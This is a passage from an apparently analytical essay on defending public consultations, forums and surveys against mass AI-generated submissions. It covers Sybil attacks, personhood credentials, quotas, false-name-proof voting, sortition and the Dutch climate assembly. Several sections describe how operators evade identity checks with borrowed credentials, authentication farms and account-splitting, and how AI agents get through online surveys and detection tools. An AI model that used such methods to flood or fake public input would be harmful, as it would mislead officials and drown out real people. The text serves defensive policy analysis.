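Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to contain most surges because fees, identity checks and caps worked when governments used them against earlier surges. The recent responses also seem effective so far. Friction is also quick to introduce, since an agency that already takes payments can raise a fee during a surge, whereas redesigning a service can take years.

That argument is fairly convincing about keeping public services running, but it is weaker for a consultation, where the result also has to be accurate. Schmitz and colleagues themselves say that friction may not deter people who set out to flood a service, and that some kinds of friction will stop working as agents improve.

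Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, has introduced a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. He told Planning Magazine that public engagement is set up so that showing an opinion takes "some friction, some effort", and that without it a politician cannot tell what matters to the public. But requiring effort only shows what matters to people if they have to make that effort themselves. A ten-minute wait between posts, for example, would inconvenience people who write their own comments without requiring any effort from someone who uses an agent.

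Dylan Plummer, who advises campaigns at the environmental group Sierra Club, disagrees in the same article, arguing that AI comments make all comments less credible and that the safeguards agencies add in response discourage real people from commenting. An agency in Southern California has already begun to consider such a safeguard, human verification for every submission. It did so after it received 20,000 emails that an AI platform may have helped to generate and its board voted 7–5 against phasing out gas appliances.

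Schmitz and colleagues agree with much of this. They warn that friction falls hardest on poorer and less digitally literate people, and that it can undo the improvements in access that agents make possible. They would prefer governments to prepare in advance, especially by building digital identity into the most exposed services, which would allow a limit per person instead of per account.

For a consultation, the disagreement is about who friction would deter. In the tram example, observed support was 53% when most people had an agent, close to the true 60%. A fee that deterred three-quarters of respondents on each side would keep observed support at 53% and cut the time needed to read the responses from 2,833 hours to about 700. But people who mildly approve of a scheme would probably drop out first. If friction returned response rates to what they were before agents, observed support would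 fall back to 30%.

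## Setting a quota per person and checking that each person is one

A per-person quota is meant to stop the operators that a rate limit misses. In the example forum, a cap of ten messages per account raised the operator's share from 78% to 84%. If the cap applied to each person instead, the operator could send only ten messages in total from all 1,000 accounts. The 100 members would still send 190, so the operator's share would be 5%.

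To enforce a quota per person, the forum has to know which accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise an operator can pose as 1,000 people and collect 1,000 quotas.

### Why a list of accounts cannot show how many people there are

The Sybil attack got its name from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher Douceur about networks of computers that store files or run calculations for each other. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

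One way to do without an authority is to set each newcomer a task that uses up resources, such as a hard computing puzzle. But an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. The system also has to test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can take one test after another under new names, without limit. A consultation that stays open for eight weeks and puts a CAPTCHA on each response has this weakness.

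Another way is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If a forum admits anyone with $q$ vouchers, an attacker who controls $q$ accounts can admit as many more as they like. Even a single attacker can get each separate group of $q$ members to vouch for a different identity if the groups don't check with each other. In a forum of 300 members that requires three vouchers, that would give the attacker 100 accounts.

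Douceur's proofs concern computers that know each other only through messages. People who have met know more about each other, so vouching can work in a village or a club. Douceur's conclusion is harder to avoid in a national consultation, where most respondents are strangers to each other and to the officials.

Douceur also warned that many systems rely on an authority without their designers realizing it. A site that allows one account per network address, for example, relies on whoever hands out the addresses, and the limit can stop working if they change how they assign them.

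### What each check reveals and whom it excludes

| Check | What it reveals | Who may be left out | How one person gets several identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A number that also links accounts on other sites | People without their own phone | Virtual numbers |
| Photo of an ID document with a selfie | Name, face and whatever else the document shows | People without documents | AI-made images, or photos bought from real people |
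| Government login | Usually the person's legal identity | People the state has not enrolled | Borrowed logins |
| Iris or face scan | Biometric data, at least to the issuer | People who distrust the scanner or live far from one | Paying others to enrol |
| Vouching by members | Who knows whom | Newcomers and people with few contacts | Groups that vouch for invented members |
| In-person event | That somebody attended | People who cannot travel or get time off | Paying others to attend |
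| Personhood credential | Only that a real person with quota left is responding | People who cannot get one from an accepted issuer | Borrowed credentials, or one from each issuer |

Phone numbers are the easiest check to add, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that a phone number is not scarce enough to show that its holder is distinct from other users. They cite an estimate that the underground market in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022, a range wide enough to suggest that little is known about the trade.

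A government identity is much harder to duplicate because the state already tries to give each person only one, but the protection it offers depends on how the site checks it. A selfie with a driving licence proves little now that AI can generate both and criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. A login run by the state avoids these problems, but it usually reveals the person's identity to somebody. Estonia's national card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online and was not designed to hide which citizen is signing.

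Around 850 million people worldwide have no official identification, and an estimated 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Even in a rich country, a town consulting on housing may want to hear from refugees and recent migrants, the residents most likely to lack papers.

Biometric schemes try to check that a person has not enrolled before, without relying on a state. The best-known is World ID, which grew out of the Worldcoin cryptocurrency project. A device photographs the person's iris and turns the image into a code, and the system checks that the code doesn't match one from an earlier enrolment. Adler and colleagues note that several governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, saying that it broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions. They add that a link to a cryptocurrency complicates the relationship between issuer and holder,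 and that a government could deny credentials to dissidents by keeping special hardware out of the country.

Vouching schemes have improved since Douceur's paper. The main idea, described in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010), is that an attacker can easily invent accounts and connect them to each other but has trouble persuading genuine members to connect to them. The invented accounts therefore form a cluster with suspiciously few links to everyone else. This limits how many identities one person can have, but not to one. *De-SyRIS* (Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani, 2026) proposes strengthening the links by having pairs of users check each other's faces.

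People can also show that they are distinct individuals by turning up in person. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) expands on an earlier proposal for "pseudonym parties", regular public gatherings where each attendee receives one digital token for voting or taking part online, without having to give a name. If all the gatherings take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's condition that the test be simultaneous. Like any in-person step, these gatherings exclude people who cannot attend.

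### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential lets someone prove that they are a distinct person without repeating the check each time. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace how the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

1. **Issue.** The person shows the issuer some evidence with an offline element, such as a passport or a visit to an office. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before, and puts one on their phone. It keeps as little information about them as it can.
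2. **Presentation.** A forum asks for proof of personhood. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns that a valid credential exists, but does not see the credential itself.
3. **Pseudonym.** The phone also gives the forum a pseudonym that works only there. The forum counts messages against it and can suspend it. On another site the same person has a different pseudonym, and nobody can match the two.
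4. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or the issuer checks from time to time that the original holder still has it.

A common way to make the pseudonym is to have the phone store a secret number $k$ and compute

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(k, \text{site name})$$

where $H$ is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and the same site always give the same result, so a second account on the forum would show up at once. A different site name gives an unrelated result. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the issuer has certified $k$ and that the phone did the calculation correctly, without disclosing $k$.

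A public body could use the title of each consultation as the site name. Each person could then respond once to each consultation, and officials could not tell whether the same person had answered two of them. For a local consultation, people would also need to prove where they live, which they could do with a separate credential.

The credential does not fully hide who a person is. A site can still recognise people by their browser, and a comment can identify its writer through personal details, such as a flood in their kitchen. The system also depends on AI being unable to break its cryptography, and since 2024 AI has found a serious weakness in at least one proposed signature scheme. Issuers should therefore be able to replace their cryptography quickly.

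#### Several issuers, and borrowed credentials

A single issuer would have a great deal of power, so Adler and colleagues recommend having several, each limited to one credential per person. A person could then hold a few credentials but not thousands, which makes a consultation's quota less exact. If a consultation accepts three issuers, one person may be able to respond three times, and an operator who needed 16,530 responses to erase the majority in the vaping consultation would need 5,510 people instead of 16,530.

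Lending credentials is a more serious problem. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can unlock many accounts. People at these farms would pass the check and hand the accounts to bots, much as existing services pay workers a fraction of a cent to solve each CAPTCHA. The farms are a prediction, but people rented out Naver accounts in 2018 for about 83 cents a day. At that price, borrowing 16,530 credentials for a day would cost about $13,700, compared with $230 for generating the comments.

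A strict quota should raise the price of borrowing a credential, because each one is good for only one response and the lender can no longer use it. But roughly 99% of people never respond to a typical local consultation, so most of them would be giving up a response they had no plan to make. The privacy rules also make lending hard to detect, since the issuer cannot see if 5,000 of its credentials were used to answer the same consultation in one night. Expiry dates and repeat checks help, though every extra check also puts off some honest holders.

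### What is in use in 2026

Most organisers in 2026 are still choosing among the older checks. Ľaš and colleagues report that even systems designed to avoid central authorities mostly rely on phone numbers or government documents to keep out fake identities. Schmitz and colleagues call for digital identity in the most exposed public services, which suggests that many of these services still lack it.

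Some of the groundwork exists. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly relevant implementation, and also point to the European Union's digital wallets. The EU's 2024 law on digital identity requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet can support an anonymous quota only if it gives each site a pseudonym that the issuer cannot trace. Naver's election rules, which allowed verified accounts three comments per article, come close to a per-person quota in a large discussion, but they rely on verifying real identities.

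#### The NIH cap on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has introduced the clearest quota of any public body in response to AI-written submissions. Grant applications are not public deliberation, but NIH faced a similar problem, because AI can now draft an application far faster than it can be reviewed.

In an August 2025 notice, NIH (2025) announced a limit on how many grant applications it would consider from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. According to University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, the limit is six per calendar year, counting new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions together. It applies to investigators who lead a project jointly as well as those who lead alone. The limit took effect on 25 September 2025 and exempts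 training grants and conference grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. Under the same policy, NIH does not treat applications that AI has substantially written as the applicant's original ideas.

NIH avoids most of the identity problem because applicants have to give a name, an employer and a research record. A false investigator would be hard to invent and pointless to fund. The obvious way round the cap is to put a colleague's name on the seventh application, in which case the colleague is lending their identity.

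The cap has not kept the total down. In September 2026, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported more than 35,000 applications under review for the next round, before the small-business applications had arrived. The previous record, from that May, was 33,640. To cope, reviewers discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings instead of about half. A government shutdown in late 2025 had also disrupted reviews, and the notice does not mention AI or the cap, so these numbers can't show what would have happened without a cap. They do show that the total can still rise under a quota per person. If most investigators used to send one or two applications a year, AI could double that without any of them reaching the cap of six.

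### Should an agent use up its operator's quota?

If each agent had its own quota, a person could get more say by starting more agents, and the average human operator on Moltbook controlled 88. An agent's messages therefore have to count against the quota of the person it acts for. Adler and colleagues suggest that the person use their credential to vouch for the agent, so that the site can see that several agents answer to the same person without learning who that is. If an agent breaks the rules and its operator does nothing, the site could suspend the operator's credential.

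A quota per person treats people who write their own messages and people who delegate to agents alike. Someone who relies on an agent because of a disability can post as many messages as everyone else. The quota also gives people a reason to pay attention to what their agents post, since a careless message uses up one they might want later.

Organisations are harder to deal with. A residents' association with 2,000 members would get nothing from a quota for persons, but if associations had their own quotas, an operator could register them as easily as accounts. One solution is to accept an association's submission as a single response that states how many members it speaks for, and leave officials to judge that figure. Letters written with a commercial tool such as the £45 planning service should count against the customer's quota, not the company's, provided the customer has approved them.

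Adler and colleagues admit that someone could verify an account personally and then hand it to an agent against the site's rules. The site usually cannot tell when this has happened. A quota limits the damage to one person's allowance, which is the main argument for relying on quotas instead of trying to detect agents.

### Counting heavy writers for less

A hard quota of ten messages stops a knowledgeable member from sending an eleventh. A softer approach is to let people write as much as they like but give each further message less weight. Under square-root weighting, $n$ messages from one person count as $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 messages count as 10. The 457 comments that one person sent on Japan's energy plan would have counted as about 21.

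In the 100-writer forum, the most active member wrote 36% of the messages. With square-root weights, that member has a weight of 10 out of a total of about 128, or 8%. But if the member spreads the same 100 messages over 100 accounts, each account has a weight of 1, for a combined weight of 100. The total rises to about 218, and the member's share rises to 46%. That is more than the 36% the member would have with no weighting, because the forum still discounts the nine members who each sent ten messages from one account.

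In general, someone who splits $n$ messages evenly over $k$ accounts gets a weight of

$$k\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}} = \sqrt{nk}$$

so quadrupling the accounts doubles the weight. The problem is not peculiar to square roots. Any formula that gives each further message less weight than the last rewards people for splitting their messages. A formula that never rewards splitting has to give later messages at least as much weight as earlier ones, which is no check on heavy writers. Soft quotas therefore need the same proof of distinct persons as hard ones.

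Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has faced this problem when distributing money. Its quadratic funding formula sets a funding target for each project by adding up the square roots of the donations and squaring the total. One donor who gives $100 generates a target of $100, whereas 100 donors who give $1 each generate one of $10,000. Someone who splits $100 across 100 accounts can therefore multiply the target a hundredfold. *Knowledge Transfer*, a post on Gitcoin's forum, calls the platform's grants "a castle in the sky" without protection against Sybil attacks.

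### Voting rules that withstand false names

Instead of identifying people, an organiser could look for a counting rule that gives nobody a reason to use false names. Economists and computer scientists call such a rule false-name-proof. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because if one person prefers A and two prefer B, the first can create two more accounts and win by three votes to two.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007), Conitzer worked out exactly which rules qualify. The proof assumes that extra votes are free, that the rule treats all options alike and may use chance, and that nobody does better by not voting. With two options, the best such rule is to choose an option if everyone votes for it, and otherwise flip a coin. Voting twice for an option then achieves no more than voting once. But as Conitzer and Yokoo point out, an option with 100 supporters and one opponent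 would win only half the time. With more than two options, the best rule first picks two of them at random, regardless of the votes.

Voting rules that don't use chance are more limited. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if people may rank the options in any order, no such rule can be false-name-proof, never penalise people for taking part, and treat all the options alike.

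No sensible government would decide by coin flip, so the practical lesson is in the assumptions. Researchers have relaxed two of them.

#### If extra votes cost something

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that the first vote is free and each further one costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options A and B have some votes, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and A is ahead, their best rule chooses A with probability

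$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\}$$

If $c$ is 0.15, a lead of three votes to two gives A a 65% chance. One more vote would raise the chance by at most 15 percentage points, which is worth exactly what the vote costs, so buying it is never worthwhile. Once the lead exceeds $1/(2c)$ votes, the majority wins with certainty. Leads tend to grow with the number of voters, so in a large enough electorate the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

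This stops being encouraging at the price of an AI-written comment, which is about 1.4 cents for 250 words on GPT-6.2 Sol. If the outcome is worth $1 million to a company, the rule would keep flipping coins until the lead reached about 36 million votes. If each extra vote also needed a borrowed credential at 83 cents, the required lead would be about 600,000. A check that people can pay to evade still helps, but only when evading it is expensive compared with what is at stake.

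The rule also fails when people share costs. If $c$ is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each, the two supporters of A can each buy one more vote. This raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found a rule that resists such groups, but it is far less responsive to voters' preferences. With $c$ at 0.1 and support for A between a third and two thirds, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. The case with shared costs is closer to a real consultation, because trade associations and campaign groups share costs among their members.

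An organiser does not have to check every voter, however. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, studied when an organiser can remove the incentive to vote under false names by checking only some groups of votes and discarding those found to share a source. An organiser could do this where the margin is small, as it was on the exemption for specialist shops in the vaping consultation.

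#### If the existing situation has an advantage

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) drop the requirement to treat the options alike and give the status quo an advantage just large enough that false identities cannot overturn it against the genuine voters' wishes.

Suppose a fraction $\sigma$ of the votes are false. In the worst case they all support the proposal. The proposal has a genuine majority only if it gets more than all the false votes plus half of the real ones:

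$$\sigma + \frac{1-\sigma}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

With 10% false votes, the proposal would need more than 55% to pass. The arithmetic is the same as for the range of observed support in the earlier estimates, and the proposal passes only if the bottom of the range is above half.

In the opposite worst case, every false vote opposes the proposal. It then passes only if more than $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}$ of genuine voters support it, which is about 61% when 10% of the votes are false. When a third or more are false, even unanimous support from genuine voters isn't enough, so the false voters can block any change, although the rule still prevents them from forcing one.

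The operator behind the vaping responses wanted to prevent a restriction, so a rule that favours the status quo would have helped them. About 76% of the responses were false, so the real respondents could not have reached the 88% threshold however they voted. The health department had to remove the false responses first.

Shahaf and colleagues also assume that everyone votes and that the organiser can estimate $\sigma$, for example by inspecting a random sample of voters. Inspection gets harder as agents improve, and low turnout among real members gives false accounts much more weight. If 10% of registered accounts are false and all of them vote, but only 20% of real members do, false votes make up 36% of the total. Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, address this by adding virtual votes for the status quo. This protects against unwanted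 change but makes it harder for real members who vote to change anything.

### When every person is real

All of these methods assume that inauthentic messages come from fake people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", campaigns that need no fake people. An organiser sends an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, through an app. A language model turns it into thousands of different messages, each matched to the background and writing style of one supporter. The supporters post the messages from their own verified accounts, and the system uses the reactions to improve the next round.

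Each account belongs to a distinct person who agreed to post, so the campaign passes every check in the table above. The deception is about whether the writers reached their views independently, which no identity check measures. Kunst and colleagues point to existing products such as Greenfly, which advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". Investigative reporters found that LogiVote, which writes a different comment for each user to post, had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The tool that Philip Morris offered smokers for the EU tobacco consultation worked in much the same way, apart from the automatic feedback.

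Quotas favour whoever can mobilise the most people, which is a serious objection to relying on them. A quota blocks nearly all the messages of a hobbyist with 1,000 fake accounts, but very few of those from a tobacco company with a customer list, a political party or a large church. Some of these organisations may also give people money or points for posting, in which case a message does not show that its sender agrees with it.

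One reply is that politics has always worked this way. Unions and charities have long given members letters to sign, and Kunst and colleagues themselves consider whether these tools could "unionize" influence, letting ordinary people match the reach that wealth and algorithms give to elites. A supporter who reads an AI-written message, agrees with it and posts it has expressed a view. An official who wants to know how many people hold that view is right to count the supporter once.

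The reply is weaker when the official wants to know how many people arrived at the view independently, or when readers take varied wording as evidence that they did. With form letters, readers can at least see that there is a common source. That is why Kunst and colleagues want regulators to focus on the organisers, for instance by treating the companies that run such apps as political action committees, which have to disclose their funding in the United States. They also want researchers to have access to platform data. A forum owner can do neither, but with a quota, an organiser who wants 16,530 responses still has to recruit at least that many willing people.

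### Anonymous speech

People also have good reasons not to prove who they are. An employee may want to comment on a rule that their employer opposes, and a tenant may want to criticise the council that houses them. Adler and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court, which called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Conitzer and Yokoo thought that most online services would fail if they demanded something like a social security number, because users are so reluctant to give it.

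A personhood credential answers part of this objection, since neither the site nor the issuer learns who wrote what. But people have to believe that, and in a government consultation the same state may issue the credential, receive the comment and have the power to demand records from a website. A cautious critic might reasonably stay silent even if the cryptography is sound. Issuers outside government would help, but only if the consultation accepts their credentials.

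Lasting pseudonyms have another drawback. On a forum that allows one account per credential, everything a member posts appears under one name. Someone who wants to ask about an abusive marriage can't open a second account, and regular readers may work out who they are from their other posts. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could allow each person a small number of accounts, such as three, that nobody can link to each other. That triples the quota, which matters little when the aim is to stop one operator from running thousands of accounts.

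Some people will still refuse a credential or be unable to get one. An organiser can accept their comments and consider their arguments, but leave these people out of any published count of people for and against. This suits a consultation, where a good argument should matter whoever sent it. It works less well on a forum, where readers see the messages directly. Adler and colleagues warn that people may discount unverified comments or dismiss them as disinformation, and some of those comments will come from the people with the most to lose by identifying themselves.

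## Choosing the participants instead of taking all comers

A per-person quota still favours whoever can mobilise the most people. Selection by lot removes this advantage. The organiser draws names from a list of residents and invites only those people, so sending more messages doesn't raise anyone's chance of being chosen. The person who sent 457 comments on Japan's energy plan would have been no more likely to be invited than a neighbour who had sent none.

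The people chosen form a mini-public. In a citizens' assembly they meet several times, often over months, and vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll they discuss the question for a shorter time and answer the same questionnaire before and after. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* defends deliberative polls on the grounds that people who volunteer to speak are likely to be unrepresentative, and that ordinary polls, even with good samples, don't measure what the public would think after considering the matter.

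### From a list of names to a recorded opinion

Organisers of assemblies usually draw twice, first to invite a large number of random people by post and then to choose the members from those who volunteer (*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). Where there is a population register, each resident appears on it once, so it largely serves as a personhood check. The UK and the US have no such register, so organisers there write to random households from postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and households that do not speak English, among others.

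The second draw corrects for skew among the volunteers. Suppose an organiser wants 100 members in a region where 40% of adults have a degree, and 1,000 people volunteer, 700 of them graduates. The organiser draws 40 members from the 700 graduates and 60 from the other 300 volunteers. Each graduate has a 5.7% chance of a seat, and each of the others has a 20% chance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that unequal chances are unavoidable when the volunteers are skewed, and that they can give people a reason to manipulate the draw. In this example, a graduate who hid the degree would be 3.5 times as likely to be chosen.

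Real assemblies balance five or six traits at once, which requires software. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose an algorithm that gives every panel meeting the targets an equal chance of being chosen. They have put one version on a website for organisers.

The members then read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups with a facilitator. In a deliberative poll on AI glasses and similar devices, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) had an advisory committee vet the briefing materials. It also had a control group answer the questionnaires before and after the event without deliberating. If support for a proposal rises from 40% to 52% among the participants and from 41% to 44% in the control group, about 9 of the 12 points are due to the event, and the other 3 probably reflect something that changed outside it.

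These groups are often small. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, covers 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado who took part in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even a random sample of 202 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and for a sample of 52 it is almost 14. A poll this small can show a large shift in opinion, but not which side of a close question has more support.

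### A thousand people at random or 100,000 messages

Suppose 60% of a country's adults support a proposal. An organiser who asks $n$ people at random will typically miss the true figure by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true level of support. With 1,000 people this is 1.5 percentage points, and the result will be within 3 points of the truth 19 times out of 20. Now suppose an open call draws 100,000 messages, of which 80,000 oppose the proposal.

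| | Random sample of 1,000 | Open call with 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Support found (true figure 60%) | Usually 57–63% | 20% |
| Margin of error by the usual formula | ±3 points | ±0.25 points |
| Actual error | Usually under 3 points | 40 points |
| Support after agents add 50,000 opposing messages | Unchanged | 13% |

The open call looks twelve times as precise because the usual formula measures only chance error, which hardly matters with 100,000 messages. The error comes from who wrote in, and more messages of the same kind do not reduce it. With a typical error of 40 points, solving for the sample size $n$ gives 0.24 / 0.16 = 1.5, so the open call is about as accurate as asking one or two people picked at random. If it were off by only 5 points, it would be as accurate as a random sample of 96.

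This comparison makes the random sample look more accurate than it would be in practice, because it assumes that everyone invited accepts. If opponents are one and a half times as likely to accept, a sample of any size will show 50% support instead of 60%. Choosing members by age or education corrects this only to the extent that those traits correlate with opinion. Selection by lot therefore stops people from gaining influence by sending more messages, but it does not by itself stop those who are keener to take part from having more influence.

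### The Dutch climate assembly

The Dutch government tried to address that problem directly in its first national citizens' assembly on climate, which met in 2025. According to the assembly's final report, Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat's *Advies*, 70,000 people received an invitation in November 2024 and 4,071 (5.8%) signed up. The organisers used age, gender, region, education and opinion on climate policy to draw 175 of them.

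The last of these, opinion on climate change, matters most. An MP had suggested that mainly people interested in the climate would sign up, and with a response rate this low they could easily have taken all the places. In the assembly, as in the country, roughly a fifth were very worried about climate change and wanted more policy, and roughly a fifth were not worried and wanted less. Each of the four opinion groups was within two percentage points of its share of the population. An organiser can match members to the population on an opinion only if a reliable survey has already measured it, so the method works for a general attitude to climate policy but not for each proposal the members will think of.

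The members met seven times between January and September, in closed sessions, to answer how people in the Netherlands could eat, use things and travel in ways that are better for the climate. Eighteen members left, mostly for personal reasons. A recommendation needed 75% of the vote, and 13 of the 23 recommendations passed. EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens' assembly* lists the results, from 80% for making clean driving more accessible to 97% for preventing food waste.

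Those majorities may be somewhat inflated. The members voted by standing in a circle and stepping forwards or backwards, so everyone could see how the others voted. People who feel outnumbered tend to keep quiet online, and some members may have found it just as hard to step back in front of 150 others. A secret ballot would have avoided this.

The government had to respond to each recommendation within six months. The cabinet accepted 41 of the 82 detailed proposals, rejected 23 and postponed a decision on 18, according to *Kennisactiviteiten voor debat over advies Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat en kabinetsreactie* (Klos, Kröger and Teunissen, 2026), a note for parliament's climate committee.

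University researchers evaluated the process for the interior ministry. According to the ministry's summary, *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad*, they concluded that the lottery had produced a good cross-section and that few members dropped out compared with other Dutch assemblies. They also found that the question was too broad and that only a small part of the public had heard of the assembly. The organisers had needed one-off permission to use the population register to invite people by name.

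The assembly was expensive. *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans* (Eerdmans and Hermans, 2025), the minister's reply to an MP, gives a budget of €6.18 million, and the chair had asked for 10–15% more. The original budget comes to about €35,000 per member, a figure that another MP used against the assembly in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

Local versions cost much less. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *Citizens' assemblies, deliberative democracy and neighbourhood governance* puts the cost of a British local authority's assembly at about £100,000 and that of a smaller citizens' jury at £25,000–30,000. In the tram example, reading the 34,000 comments would take 2,833 hours and cost about £57,000 at £20 an hour. A town that expects that many comments could pay for a jury with about half that money.

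### Where volume can still get in

An operator who cannot get into an assembly can still try to influence what it discusses. The Dutch province of Drenthe used a residents' survey to help choose the topic of its 2024 assembly. According to Jasperse, de Zeeuw and Teule (2025), in *Evaluation report*, access to care scored highest, averaging 4.25 out of 5, but the province was not responsible for care. The other five topics were only a few hundredths of a point apart. If the lowest of the five averaged 4 and the highest 4.05, fake responses rating the lowest 5 would have brought it level with the highest by making up a twentieth of the survey. But the provincial parliament made the final choice, using set criteria, and picked housing.

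Organised groups can also lobby those who write the question. In June 2025 the Dutch MP Vermeer asked the climate minister about emails which, the MP said, showed that the protest group Extinction Rebellion had helped to prepare the national assembly (*Vragen van het lid Vermeer*, 2025). This is an allegation, and the minister had earlier said that the cabinet and parliament developed the question together. Opponents also objected to the question itself, because asking how to live in a more climate-friendly way seems to assume that there should be more climate policy.

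The number of registrations can also affect the draw if anyone may enter it. Drenthe posted 30,000 letters, but it also advertised on social media and let every resident register. It drew 162 members from 2,359 registrations. If a campaign had persuaded another 500 people with the usual mix of ages and backgrounds to register, it could have expected about 28 of the 162 seats. Agents could fill in the registration forms, but real people would still have to attend. A draw limited to people who received a letter, like the national one, is much harder to pack.

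Once the members are known, they are easy to target because there are so few of them. At late-2026 prices, GPT-6.2 Sol could write 1,000 different 250-word messages to each of 175 members for about $2,500. Closing sessions and keeping names private help protect members. Organisers of the 2025 citizens' assembly in Vilnius reduced publicity while it was meeting to protect members from pressure, but *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Vilnius Citizens' Assembly* (Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė, 2026) reports that it was then hard to regain the media's attention.

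Members can also bring AI into the discussion themselves. A chatbot can explain a briefing paper to someone who finds it difficult, which makes the discussion more equal. But if 60 members ask the same model at home for the best arguments about a flight tax, they will return with similar lists, and it will sound as if 60 people thought of the same points independently. Organisers can reduce this by having members do most of their learning in the room and by asking them where their arguments came from.

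Some deliberations use AI to run the discussion. In November 2025, Stanford used an AI-assisted online platform to hold a deliberative poll about AI agents with 503 people in the US and India. When a deliberation is online, organisers can also be less sure that the person on the screen is the one they selected.

Finally, the number of supporters can matter again after an assembly has finished. Supporters of the Dutch assembly opened an online declaration of support, which EP Groningen describes as a way to show that millions of people agree with the 175 members. A few operators of AI agents could inflate the number of signatures as easily as any other count of public support.

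### AI answers in online surveys

Some organisers recruit through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. Drenthe used its own panel of about 6,000 residents as one of several channels. France avoided panels for its 2025 convention on children's time. A polling company phoned randomly generated numbers to find 130 citizens, according to CESE's *Lancement du tirage au sort pour la Convention citoyenne* (2025).

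Panels are cheaper, but a published margin of error can make them look like random samples. The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Democracy* (2026) recruited 1,200 US adults through several opt-in panels, with a response rate of 8.3%, and reports a margin of 2.9 points, about what the formula gives for a random sample of that size. That margin does not account for differences between people who join panels and people who do not, or for answers that did not come from people.

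The second problem seems small so far. A 2025 study by the political scientist Sean Westwood found that AI could technically get through online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that looked for this in practice. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses collected by 12 companies contained text that a human probably did not write, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, Amazon Mechanical Turk.

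The survey company Prolific paid for the April study, and two of its employees co-wrote it. The study relied on Prolific's own detection tool, which outside researchers cannot examine. In a test, the tool correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. That is a good result for the five AI systems tested, but someone trying to evade the tool might do better. The flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were poor, whereas the AI systems that the researchers tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

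*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, similarly concludes from two studies that poor methods and fraudulent human respondents cause most of the problems with online data collection, while AI agents are an emerging threat. Prolific's lead researcher told Retraction Watch that it was now hard to predict even a couple of months ahead.

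If 1% of responses are false, they can move a result by at most one point, and 16% by at most 16. People who fake survey responses have mostly wanted the payment and have no reason to agree with each other, but an operator who wanted to influence a vote on vaping would give the same answer every time. The current rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government announced that a panel survey would decide a contested question.

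### Appointing agents to speak for people

Another approach is to let AI agents take part but fix their number, with each agent speaking for one person or one section of the public. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in November 2026, in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then joins a written discussion in which every agent sends one message per round. After each round a separate AI, the policy writer, revises a draft.

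Anthis and colleagues first had agents representing simulated people hold 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. The agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the wording. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, in which the group divides a budget among four priorities.

#### What gives an agent more influence

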